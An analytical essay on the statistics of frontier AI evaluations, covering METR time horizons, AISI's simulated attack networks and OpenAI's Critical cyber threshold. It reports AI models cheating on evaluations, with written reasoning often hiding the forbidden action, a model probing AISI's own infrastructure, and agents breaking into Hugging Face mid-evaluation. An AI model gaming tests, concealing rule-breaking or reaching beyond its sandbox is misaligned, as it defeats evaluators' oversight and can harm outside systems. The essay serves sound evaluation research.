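| 90% | about 56,000 hours |
| 95% | no finite value |

In a suite with five 16-hour tasks, solving one more of them raises the success rate at that length by 20 percentage points, enough to move the horizon from 25 hours to 189. The lower end of the range is less uncertain, because a short horizon would make the model's successes on long tasks very unlikely. Resampling also leaves the upper end more uncertain than the lower. With 80 task families, about 37% of resamples leave out any given family, and if that family contains most of the model's failures on long tasks, the refitted horizon is much longer.

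In its February 2026 progress report, METR called its expanded task suite "nearly saturated". *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the suite, which has 228 tasks. Thirty-one of them take a human eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those.

### Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours"

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" and a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in the test suite were that long. The same day, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

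The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 8.5 hours. METR says "at least" 16 hours because its best estimate fell somewhere above 16 hours, the point beyond which it doesn't trust its task suite. The 16-hour figure is therefore a censored point estimate, and a true horizon of 10 hours would still be inside the interval. Quoting 16 hours as a value established with 95% confidence nearly doubles the actual lower bound.

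The five longest tasks are too few to settle on their own whether the horizon exceeds 16 hours. By the exact binomial bound, five successes in five tasks support a success rate of at least 55% on tasks of that kind, which is barely enough for a 50% horizon. Four successes support a rate of at least only 34%. Most of the evidence for a horizon that long must therefore come from shorter tasks, through the assumed shape of the curve.

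METR had corrected a mistake in its fitting two months earlier. Until 3 March 2026, the procedure penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. Most of the data on a strong model come from tasks shorter than its horizon, and a flatter curve through those data crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models. The error was modest compared with the trend. At a doubling time of four months, a 20% cut equals less than six weeks of progress. The Mythos Preview figure came after the correction.

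Other choices that METR considers reasonable also change the estimates near the edge of the suite. METR tested them mainly on Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest 50% horizon. Using different curve shapes shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning tasks on which it had done well. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now strictly better. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and removing them let it drop more steeply.

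METR's intervals leave out the error in its human task durations. METR estimates that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Tasks whose lengths were overestimated are more likely to end up among the longest in the suite, so the longest durations are probably too long. METR's rough correction would shorten the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. If the 30% reduction also applied to Mythos Preview, its horizon would fall from 8.5 hours to about 6.

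Most of these adjustments lower the 50% horizon, but correcting for weak elicitation would raise it. METR tested an early version of the model, which might have solved more tasks with a better scaffold or a larger budget. Mythos Preview's horizon may well be "at least 16 hours" under better conditions, but that would be a judgement about elicitation, which the interval doesn't measure. In a METR note from January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors had already warned that many people overstate the precision of the horizons.

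The shortage of long tasks affects the 80% horizon less, because this horizon is shorter and so falls further within the range of task lengths in METR's suite. AISI used 80% horizons when it compared METR's trend with its own. From METR's data, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it, so the trend hardly depends on this one model.

### Six solved tasks out of six

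The longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite are 12 hours, shorter than METR's longest. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even under the token cap. AISI therefore shows a very wide upper error bar for the model and says its tasks aren't long enough to determine how sharply reliability would fall on longer ones.

Six out of six sounds like strong evidence for an 80% horizon of at least eight hours. Treat the six tasks as independent draws from the wider class of cyber tasks of that length, and let p be the share of the class that the model can solve. For a perfect record, the one-sided 95% bound comes from:

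p^6 = 0.05, which gives p = 0.05^(1/6) = 0.61

Solving all six tasks supports a solve rate of at least 61%, not 80%. A model that could solve 70% of such tasks would still solve all six about 12% of the time. To support 80%, AISI would need to see a model solve 14 out of 14 tasks. More attempts at the same six wouldn't help, because the uncertainty is about other tasks.

Even the 61% bound assumes that the tasks are independent. If they came in pairs that tested the same skill, the suite would have only three independent tests, and the bound would drop to 37%. Shorter tasks provide some further evidence, since a model that solves nearly everything up to eight hours probably doesn't get sharply worse at nine. The fitted curve reasonably uses that evidence, but the 80% horizon then depends partly on the curve's assumed shape.

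### GPT-5.6 Sol's three horizons

In METR's other difficult case, the result depended on how cheating was scored. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

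Suppose a model attempts a task ten times. It cheats in four attempts, and of the other six, four succeed and two fail. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 67% if they are excluded, and 80% if they count as successes.

METR's standard method counts cheating runs as failures. It measures how often the model completes tasks within the rules, given its tendency to break them. This probably understates what the model could do honestly, because some of the cheating runs might have succeeded without the cheating. The 11.3-hour estimate has a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours.

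The 71-hour figure, which leaves out the runs with cheating, would estimate the model's time horizon if it never cheated, but only if the discarded runs were otherwise like the ones METR kept. If a model cheats mostly when it is stuck, discarding those runs removes likely failures and makes the estimated horizon too long. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, and the interval around the estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours.

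The figure of more than 270 hours reflects how often the scorer accepted the model's work, whether or not the model cheated. It doesn't measure difficulty in human time, because METR assigned each task the time a person needs to solve it properly, and a shortcut may take far less. No task in the suite exceeds 30 hours, so the figure is also at least nine times the length of the longest task.

If the evaluator caught every cheat in the ten invented runs, the model's success rate would have been between 40% and 80% had it followed the rules throughout. Fitted time horizons don't have guaranteed bounds like these, because extra successes on short tasks can shorten them, as the Opus 4.6 experiment showed. So 11.3 hours isn't strictly the lowest value that runs without cheating could have produced.

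METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The result depends too much on which cheating METR detected and how it scored that cheating, and two of the figures lie far beyond the range in which the suite is reliable. METR adds that the prompts and exact task wording can change how often a model cheats. The model's rank is also uncertain. The news outlet Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure puts Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview, whereas the other two scoring rules would put it far ahead of both.

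METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. The judgement may be correct, but it is much less independent than a horizon measured by METR would have been.

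### Why undetected cheating removes the floor

AISI measured cheating on hacking tasks themselves in its July 2026 study, using an automated monitor to read the record of each run. The Decoder gives the rates of attempted cheating for the five models:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

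The first figure comes from 67 runs out of 475, with a sampling error of about 3 percentage points either way, so the order of the three OpenAI models means little. AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how often it cheats. The rates count attempts, many of which may have failed, so subtracting them from a score would not correct it.

They are also lower bounds, because the monitor misses some cases. AISI estimated how many by testing the monitor on cheating that people had already found by hand. This check is sensible, but it can't count cases that both the people and the monitor would overlook. Asking the models or reading their written reasoning wouldn't find all the missed cases either. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Sol's written reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cases, and Opus 4.7 had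 no written reasoning for that action in 87% of its cases.

Missed cheating does more damage to a lower bound than a refusal or a tight budget, which only hides successes. An undetected cheat adds a success that the model didn't earn:

reported success rate = genuine success rate + undetected cheating

The reported rate is then an upper bound on the genuine rate in those runs. To get a lower bound, the evaluator has to put an upper limit on the share of runs that are undetected cheats. If a model succeeds in 60% of its runs, and the evaluator can show that at most 5% of all runs are undetected cheats, the genuine rate is at least 55%. Without such a limit, only successes that someone has checked and confirmed as genuine count towards the lower bound. AISI's manual review of transcripts for its published results is meant to provide this check.

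Because there are few long tasks, misjudging one can change the result substantially. If Mythos Preview had solved one of AISI's six longest tasks only by cheating, and nobody had noticed, its genuine record would be five out of six, and the solve rate supported by the results would fall from 61% to 42%. This is less likely than a single missed cheat, because every success on that task would have to come from cheating. Weak elicitation might lower the score at the same time, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

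### What a rule-breaking run can still show

If a model breaks the rules and bypasses the intended problem, its success is no evidence that it can solve that problem. The run may still be good evidence that the model can do whatever it did instead, which matters because a real attacker has no rules to follow.

How much cheating shows about a model's offensive skill depends on the obstacle. Finding a published answer online takes little such skill, but getting past a working security barrier takes more. A verified case of the latter is a lower bound on that skill for that system under those conditions. Even a failed attempt can show how a model behaves. On one task that AISI had misconfigured and made unsolvable, a model tried to reach AISI's own evaluation infrastructure from outside and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less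 secure infrastructure.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder reported that they were trying to get a benchmark solution, while METR's investigation in August pointed mainly to an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. The runs were useless as scores on the intended tasks, but they showed that a large group of agents could compromise a real organisation's systems, which a test on an undefended simulated network cannot show.

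Such evidence doesn't fit into a time horizon, because nobody has timed a human on the improvised task and the model has usually done it only once. A single success shows that something is possible, but not how often it would work. An evaluator can report the evidence separately and describe the barrier and the help the model had.

### METR's longer tasks

METR has since changed what it tests. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on just five tasks, focusing on how the model might speed up AI research. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest results on public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and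 that the length of tasks they can finish keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

A work week is about 40 hours, longer than any task in the old suite, so the new tasks raise the length at which time horizons are censored, but how long the tasks take humans is still uncertain. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the added tasks as *estimated* to take people far longer, and few evaluators can afford to pay many experts for a week of timed work each.

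METR also added tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on them. According to Newsroom America, the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Much offensive cyber work is easier to check, since an exploit either works or doesn't, though choosing a target or deciding when to stop is harder to check.

Naam makes a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares METR's horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that models handle much shorter tasks in real research work than the benchmark trend would predict. The companies' work is a different mix of tasks, so this doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. But METR itself describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and has found that agents do worse on messier ones. A lower bound measured on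 METR's tasks may therefore be too high for attacks on real networks.

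## Attacks on simulated networks from The Last Ones to Zero Energy

Cyber ranges are closer to a real intrusion than METR's tasks are, because the model has to work its way through a whole network. The score is based on whether the model takes over the target, so it doesn't require a fitted curve or an estimate of human time. AISI has published results on three ranges: The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy. In April 2026, the best model completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs. By November, a newer model had completed Zero Energy, which AISI had designed to be much harder, in all twelve runs.

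### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that its 32 steps would take a human about 20 hours. The designers placed vulnerabilities along the way, so a complete attack route exists. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody defends. It is not penalized for setting off alarms.

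AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6. Most of the gain over Opus 4.6 came from the complete runs. One possible explanation is a hard obstacle somewhere past the middle of the chain that Mythos Preview sometimes got through.

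Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's average progress was still rising at that limit, so at least some of the seven unfinished runs are probably censored. AISI concluded that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself once it had access to the network, but said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. This lower bound is carefully limited, though it covers multiple systems and the model had taken over only one network.

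Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of system that runs physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, which looks like evidence that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. But AISI explained that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range. To complete Cooling Tower, a model has to get through both kinds of section:

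P(complete) = P(pass the IT sections) × P(finish the industrial part after passing them)

If the first factor is close to zero, the product is too, whatever the second factor is. When a model got stuck in the IT sections, its skill with industrial systems was not measured.

A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts in May, the first time any model had done so. As explained earlier, three successes in ten support a success rate of at least 8.7%. A product of two probabilities can't be larger than either of them, so 8.7% is also a lower bound on the success rate for each part of the attack.

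### Three in ten against six in ten

The newer checkpoint also completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as often as the first. AISI took the newer checkpoint's results as a sign that a later version of the same model can change estimates of frontier capability without a new product release. This is plausible, but the two scores on The Last Ones are weak evidence for it.

Fisher's exact test is a standard way to compare two such scores. Between them, the checkpoints made 20 attempts and completed nine. If they were equally capable, those nine completions would fall at random among the 20 attempts. The probability that one checkpoint would get three or fewer of them, and the other six or more, is:

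2 × [C(9,0)·C(11,10) + C(9,1)·C(11,9) + C(9,2)·C(11,8) + C(9,3)·C(11,7)] / C(20,10) ≈ 0.37

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A gap this large would appear more than a third of the time even if the checkpoints had the same true success rate. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 runs of each checkpoint to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The same calculation applies to GPT-5.5, which completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The results don't show that it is worse than the newer checkpoint, or equal to the older one.

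Completion rates on a long chain are also very sensitive to small changes in the reliability of each step. Suppose each of the 32 steps has the same chance q of success and a run ends at the first failure. The completion rate is then q³², so raising q from 96.3% to 98.4% doubles the completion rate from 30% to 60%. This calculation only illustrates the effect, since real steps differ in difficulty and a model can usually try a step again.

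The Cooling Tower result raises the lower bound without any such comparison. Before May, nobody knew whether a model could complete that range, and a single genuine completion would have been enough to show that one could. It is less certain that the newer checkpoint is better at Cooling Tower than the older one. If the older one also made ten attempts, a change from zero to three completions has a two-sided p-value of 0.21, so luck could explain the difference.

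### A hardened network with no planted route

AISI wrote in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show which of the best models was stronger, and it then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), published on 1 December, reports the results for the hardest range so far.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, which quotes AISI's technical report, describes three separate Windows environments for the company's corporate, management and research systems. The protections include single sign-on,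 a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated software that guards individual machines. The model starts on its own machine with access to the network but no login. Its goal is to gain administrator control of the research systems, and it gets no other guidance.

The designers planted no route to that goal. A success is therefore more impressive than one on The Last Ones, because the model has to find a weakness that nobody planted. But a failure is also harder to interpret, because there might be no route at all. The NCSC's review had found no complete path to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models lacked skill or the task was impossible.

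GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range the first time AISI used it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. OpenAI already placed both Astra models at the Critical cyber level of its safety framework.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs solved | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed | none |
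| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | |
| One-sided 95% lower bound on success rate | 78% | 76% | 0% |

The lower bounds come from the same formula as before. GPT-6 Astra had a twelfth run, which stopped early. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, attributes this to an unrelated infrastructure problem. If so, leaving the run out is fair. Counting it as a failure would lower the bound to 66%.

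GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. With AISI's usual cap of 2.5 million tokens for short tasks, it would probably have scored zero. Even a cap of 50 million would have cut its score from twelve out of twelve to at most six, because at least half the runs needed more than that. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, much less than the median run.

The Astra models' success showed that the range could be solved, which made Sol's failures informative. Luck can't plausibly explain the difference. If Sol had made only three attempts, the probability that all three failures among the fifteen runs would be Sol's by chance would be 1 in 455. Still, Sol's score of zero doesn't set an upper bound on what it could do with a larger budget or a better scaffold.

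Testing on a single network can also make progress look more abrupt than it is. If the network has one obstacle that Sol can't pass and Astra nearly always can, the models will score 0% and 100%, even if they differ only moderately in general skill. Progress looks more gradual on a benchmark of many separate targets. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which tested both models on real software and hardware, the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for Sol to 39% for Astra.

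### Which way the test conditions push

The most serious problem with the test was a fault in the range's router, which AISI's review had missed. The fault let the models reach protected internal services directly from their starting machine, though AISI had intended them to break into the company's externally exposed machines first. The models still had no login credentials, but AISI, quoted by Mathur, said they began "from a position of assumed compromise". The result may therefore overstate how well a model can break in from outside and take over the research systems. Nobody knows by how much, because no run had to break into the exposed machines first.

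The fault let the models skip only part of the problem. They still had to get past hardened services and gain administrator control, so the fault doesn't invalidate everything after that stage. Their success is valid for an attacker who has already reached the internal network but has no login. Real attackers do get into this position, for instance by compromising an employee's laptop, though they would then often have some of that employee's credentials too.

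The absence of a response team biases the results in the same direction. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no human or AI analyst watched for the attack or tried to stop it. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give an alert team plenty of time to respond. The size of the effect depends on how quickly defenders react. Suppose, for illustration, that they stop an intrusion after T hours on average and are equally likely to do so at any moment. An attack that needs t hours then has a chance of about e^(−t/T) of finishing first. If T is 24 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack would have about a 53% chance of finishing first, and GPT-6 Astra's only 17%. If T is 6 hours, even the faster model's chance would fall to 8%. The difference in speed could therefore matter a great deal against active defenders, even though the two models' success rates are indistinguishable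 without them.

These figures are invented, and a model might adapt. An attacker could ask it to work quietly, which may take longer but leave fewer traces. The range did not measure the speed of a stealthy attack or its chance of success.

AISI had also turned off a set of Windows security features, including one that protects stored login secrets, because they didn't work well with the range's use of virtual machines inside other virtual machines. The result may be too high for networks that use these features, though not for those that leave them off. The systems also had no patches from September or later, so they were missing at least two months of updates when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. If the models relied on flaws that the later patches fix, an organization that installs updates within days would be a harder target, though many organizations take longer.

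AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards in OpenAI's public versions. This is the right choice for measuring capability, but the result overstates what an ordinary customer could do with the public version, unless they got around the safeguards. It is a more direct measure of what someone could do with an unprotected copy.

Other conditions probably made the results too low. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up documentation or download tools. This also kept them from finding answers online, which makes the successes easier to trust. Help Net Security reports that AISI expects a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could improve the results. GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate was already 100%, so any improvement would have to show up as faster or cheaper attacks, or as successes on a harder range.

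Zero Energy's size and design could make its results overstate or understate how well a model would do against a real network. It is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services, which Help Net Security quotes AISI as calling "unusual today". A model that does well against it might struggle with cloud-based identity systems. But the range also lacks real users to deceive and forgotten old machines, which are both common ways into a real network.

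Taken together, the conditions leave a lower bound on one claim and none on several that sound similar.

| Claim about GPT-6.2 Astra | What the test supports |
|---|---|
| With safeguards off and a start inside Zero Energy but no login, it can take administrator control of the research systems | Shown; success rate of at least 78% |
| It can do this from outside the network | No lower bound, because the router fault removed that stage |
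| It can do this on other hardened networks | Very little, because AISI tested one network |
| It can do this before a response team stops it | Not tested |
| A customer can do this with the public version | Not tested |

Readers are most likely to take the third claim from the headline. AISI didn't choose Zero Energy at random, but even if it were a random draw from all hardened company networks, one network solved out of one would only support the claim that the success rate across them is at least 5%.

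### From the range to real networks

*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) quotes AISI as writing that its findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling". AISI gave a reason beyond the usual ones about budget and scaffold. The models had formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges, and it led AISI to believe that the models' capabilities probably exceed what it measured. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how large the gap is. Some of the novelty may also come from the range rather than the models, since an attack along a planted route requires less original research.

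The opposing argument is that simulated networks without defenders exaggerate the danger to real organizations. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, partly agrees. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he says the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and that it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks by themselves.

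AISI's statement and the objection can both be right. AISI's statement is about what the models can do in the tested setting, while the objection is about how often they would succeed elsewhere, which also depends on the targets and their defenders. The same result can therefore understate the models' capability in the test and overstate their success rate elsewhere. The objection is strongest for a well-run organization whose staff watch the network day and night. It is much weaker for a small company whose network nobody monitors, because the test's lack of a response team is realistic there.

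Attackers who can choose among many networks also don't need to succeed against a typical one. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, a 5% success rate would mean spending about $3,400 per compromised organization, if failed runs cost no more than successful ones. So attacks could still be cheap even if the average success rate across real networks were far below 78%.

Evidence from real systems is harder to compare with a range, but it shows that the underlying weaknesses exist outside simulations. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration errors in a staging copy of its own research platform and found several real ones, including a previously unknown error that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Staff directed the models and wanted them to succeed, so this was not an attack. Still, it makes the router fault look less artificial, because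 networks normally contain mistakes that reviewers miss, even at an institute that specializes in security testing.

O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the NCSC has seen a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, some of which took services offline or breached systems. The attackers exploited known vulnerabilities, often with cheap open models, but were faster and more persistent than before. This confirms that AI helps against poorly maintained real networks. It doesn't show that a model can get through a hardened one on its own, which is the new part of the Zero Energy result. On the real software and hardware in Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the hard challenges and solved none in the top "elite" category.

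AISI plans to strengthen the isolation of Zero Energy's network and to test attacks that start outside and inside it. If it runs the same checkpoint from both positions, with the same budget and scaffold, the difference in results will show how much the router fault helped. Measuring the effect of a response team would also require comparing runs with and without one.

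## GPT-6 Astra and the capability that could not be ruled out

OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical cyber level three months before AISI published the Zero Energy results. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, and on 1 September it said the model had reached it. These two claims need different evidence.

### Three verdicts

A capability threshold asks a yes-or-no question, but test results allow three answers. Let K be the threshold, L the highest floor that testing has established and U the lowest ceiling:

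- reached: L ≥ K
- ruled out: U < K
- undetermined: L < K ≤ U

Without an upper bound on what a model can do, nobody can rule the capability out. More testing can then only change the model's status from "undetermined" to "reached". A developer that places a model below a threshold may have an argument for an upper bound, or may only mean that its tests haven't shown the capability so far.

OpenAI's thresholds come from its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets which safeguards a dangerous capability requires. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for the Critical cyber level, and a model needs to meet only one:

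1. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
2. It can devise and carry out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI can show that a model has reached the level with a lower bound on one condition, but it needs upper bounds on both to rule the level out. Words such as "many" and "hardened" also leave K vague, so two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model has reached the level.

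### From High to Critical

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cyber security, the level below Critical. OpenAI did this as a precaution, which is a decision about safeguards that a developer can make before determining whether a model has reached that level. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company tested for the High level with CVE-Bench and an internal set of capture-the-flag tasks, but has since retired both because models had saturated them. OpenAI's safeguards combine trained refusals, classifiers that look for misuse, and later review to find and stop abusers. OpenAI says it has strengthened these safeguards with every launch since February.

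The August statement, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), concerned a model still in development. OpenAI cited internal evaluations from the preceding few days and expert assessments, but published no scores and named no tests. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" is true of any strong model whose capability has no known upper bound, probably including GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had assessed as High. The statement was still informative because OpenAI had not said this about Sol, which suggests that the lower bound on Astra's capability had moved close to the threshold.

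OpenAI acted before it had a firmer conclusion. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks as well, but it attributes that pause to the Hugging Face attack in July.

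By 1 September, OpenAI had benchmark scores and results from expert-supervised tests. Astra's most striking score was 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. It was also the least useful score, because OpenAI believes the model's exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated it. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published one and used that instead. The score is therefore not a lower bound on how well Astra exploits flaws it hasn't seen before.

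OpenAI therefore built a newer version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra managed to run its own code on the target much more often than Sol did, with far fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that were not publicly known.

The best evidence came from tests on widely used products, which OpenAI has not named because some systems may still be vulnerable. Its experts supervised the runs for safety and checked the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, web access and up to 64 subagents to work on parts of the task. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a hardened browser, including an escape from the sandbox that isolates web content from the rest of the computer. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the official release. OpenAI asked Astra to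 adapt the attack to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

Without the experts' check, OpenAI would have reported a lower bound for a weaker browser than the one people use. Astra's second success corrected this. Together, the two tests show that Astra can break into at least two hardened products without expert guidance, although a person had to ask for the second attempt on the browser.

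But the first condition requires "many" systems, and OpenAI doesn't say how many products it tried. If it tried only these two, two successes support a success rate of at least 22% on similar products. If it tried ten and reported the two that worked, the bound falls to 3.7%. Some of OpenAI's other results cover more targets. On Sandbox Bench, an internal set of 22 challenges in which all but one of the flaws were zero-days, Astra solved ten and Sol one. But these challenges test outer layers of protection, and a real system would have more layers behind them. OpenAI's evidence for "hardened" therefore comes largely from different tests than its evidence for "many", and combining the two took some judgement.

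The judgement was reasonable, because OpenAI is unlikely to have picked by chance the only two hardened products that Astra could defeat. However, outsiders cannot yet check the tests on unnamed products, which weakens the case.

By the time of the declaration, OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It had restarted a large training run on 28 August, after setting new security requirements. It released the model on 3 September, at first limiting the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, and Sol 59%, on a set of prompts designed to get around its cyber refusals. These rates have no bearing on the verdict, because refusals limit what customers can get from the model rather than what it is capable of.

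### Irregular's failures on hardened targets

More reassuringly, Irregular's assessment from the same month states that the capabilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, Irregular's suite of real software and hardware, and Sol solved 34. Neither solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest category, Elite.

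This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own browser test. Irregular also reports a successful attack on a common browser, but it had switched off the sandbox for that challenge, so the exploit alone would not have taken over an ordinary browser. In OpenAI's test, Astra escaped the sandbox as well.

The test conditions could explain the difference. OpenAI gave Astra web access, dozens of subagents and 41 hours in total, whereas Irregular tested it without public internet access. Irregular doesn't publish its limits on tokens, time or attempts, so readers can't tell how many of Astra's 140 failures were runs cut off by those limits. It also doesn't define "fully hardened" or say how many of its targets qualified. The phrase may mean the seven Elite challenges, all of which Astra failed. Even if those seven were a random sample of fully hardened targets, the failures would rule out only success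 rates above 35%, and only for the method that Irregular used.

The same reasoning applies to AISI's later report that Astra took over Zero Energy, a hardened simulated network, in all 11 completed runs. Zero Energy lacked some protections, and Irregular might not have called it fully hardened. The tasks also differed, since many of Irregular's challenges required finding a new flaw in a single product, while an attacker can also take over a network through a series of configuration errors and known weaknesses. A model may be much better at one kind of task than the other.

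Even if the targets had been identical, the two results would be compatible, because Irregular reported what happened under its conditions and AISI showed what was possible under others. Irregular's test could not establish that Astra was unable to attack fully hardened targets, and Irregular doesn't claim that it did. It refers only to the capabilities "we observed", and a reader who overlooks those two words will mistake the failures for an upper limit on Astra's capability. OpenAI was right not to let the failures cancel its own successes. If two sound tests give different lower bounds, the model's capability is at least as high as the higher one.

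### What it takes to rule a capability out

An inability argument is a structured case that a system cannot cause a certain harm because it lacks the necessary capability. AISI published a template for such arguments in 2024, with cyber attacks as the example. The template requires proxy tasks, strong elicitation and a margin for later improvement.

A proxy task is a safe test that a model should be able to pass if it has the dangerous capability. The argument then runs:

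1. If the model could carry out the attack, it could do the proxy task.
2. It cannot do the proxy task, even with strong elicitation.
3. Therefore it cannot carry out the attack.

Either premise could be false. A model might manage a real attack by a route that doesn't involve the skill in the proxy task, or the evaluators might not have tried hard enough.

The margin covers what other people may get out of the model later. If h is the model's measured ability and G the largest factor by which better methods could raise it, the evaluator has to show that

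h × G < K

Say the threshold is an attack that would take a skilled person 40 hours. In AISI's tests of short tasks, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the frontier time horizon about sevenfold. To leave room for that gain, the model's horizon at the smaller budget would have to be below 40/7, or 5.7 hours. If a better scaffold could double it again, the limit would be 2.9 hours. (A horizon is tied to a success rate, so a careful argument would also have to cover attackers who can live with frequent failures.)

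Nobody knows G, the possible gain. The measured sevenfold gain is only a lower bound on it, so every inability argument depends on a judgement that there is no much larger improvement left to find.

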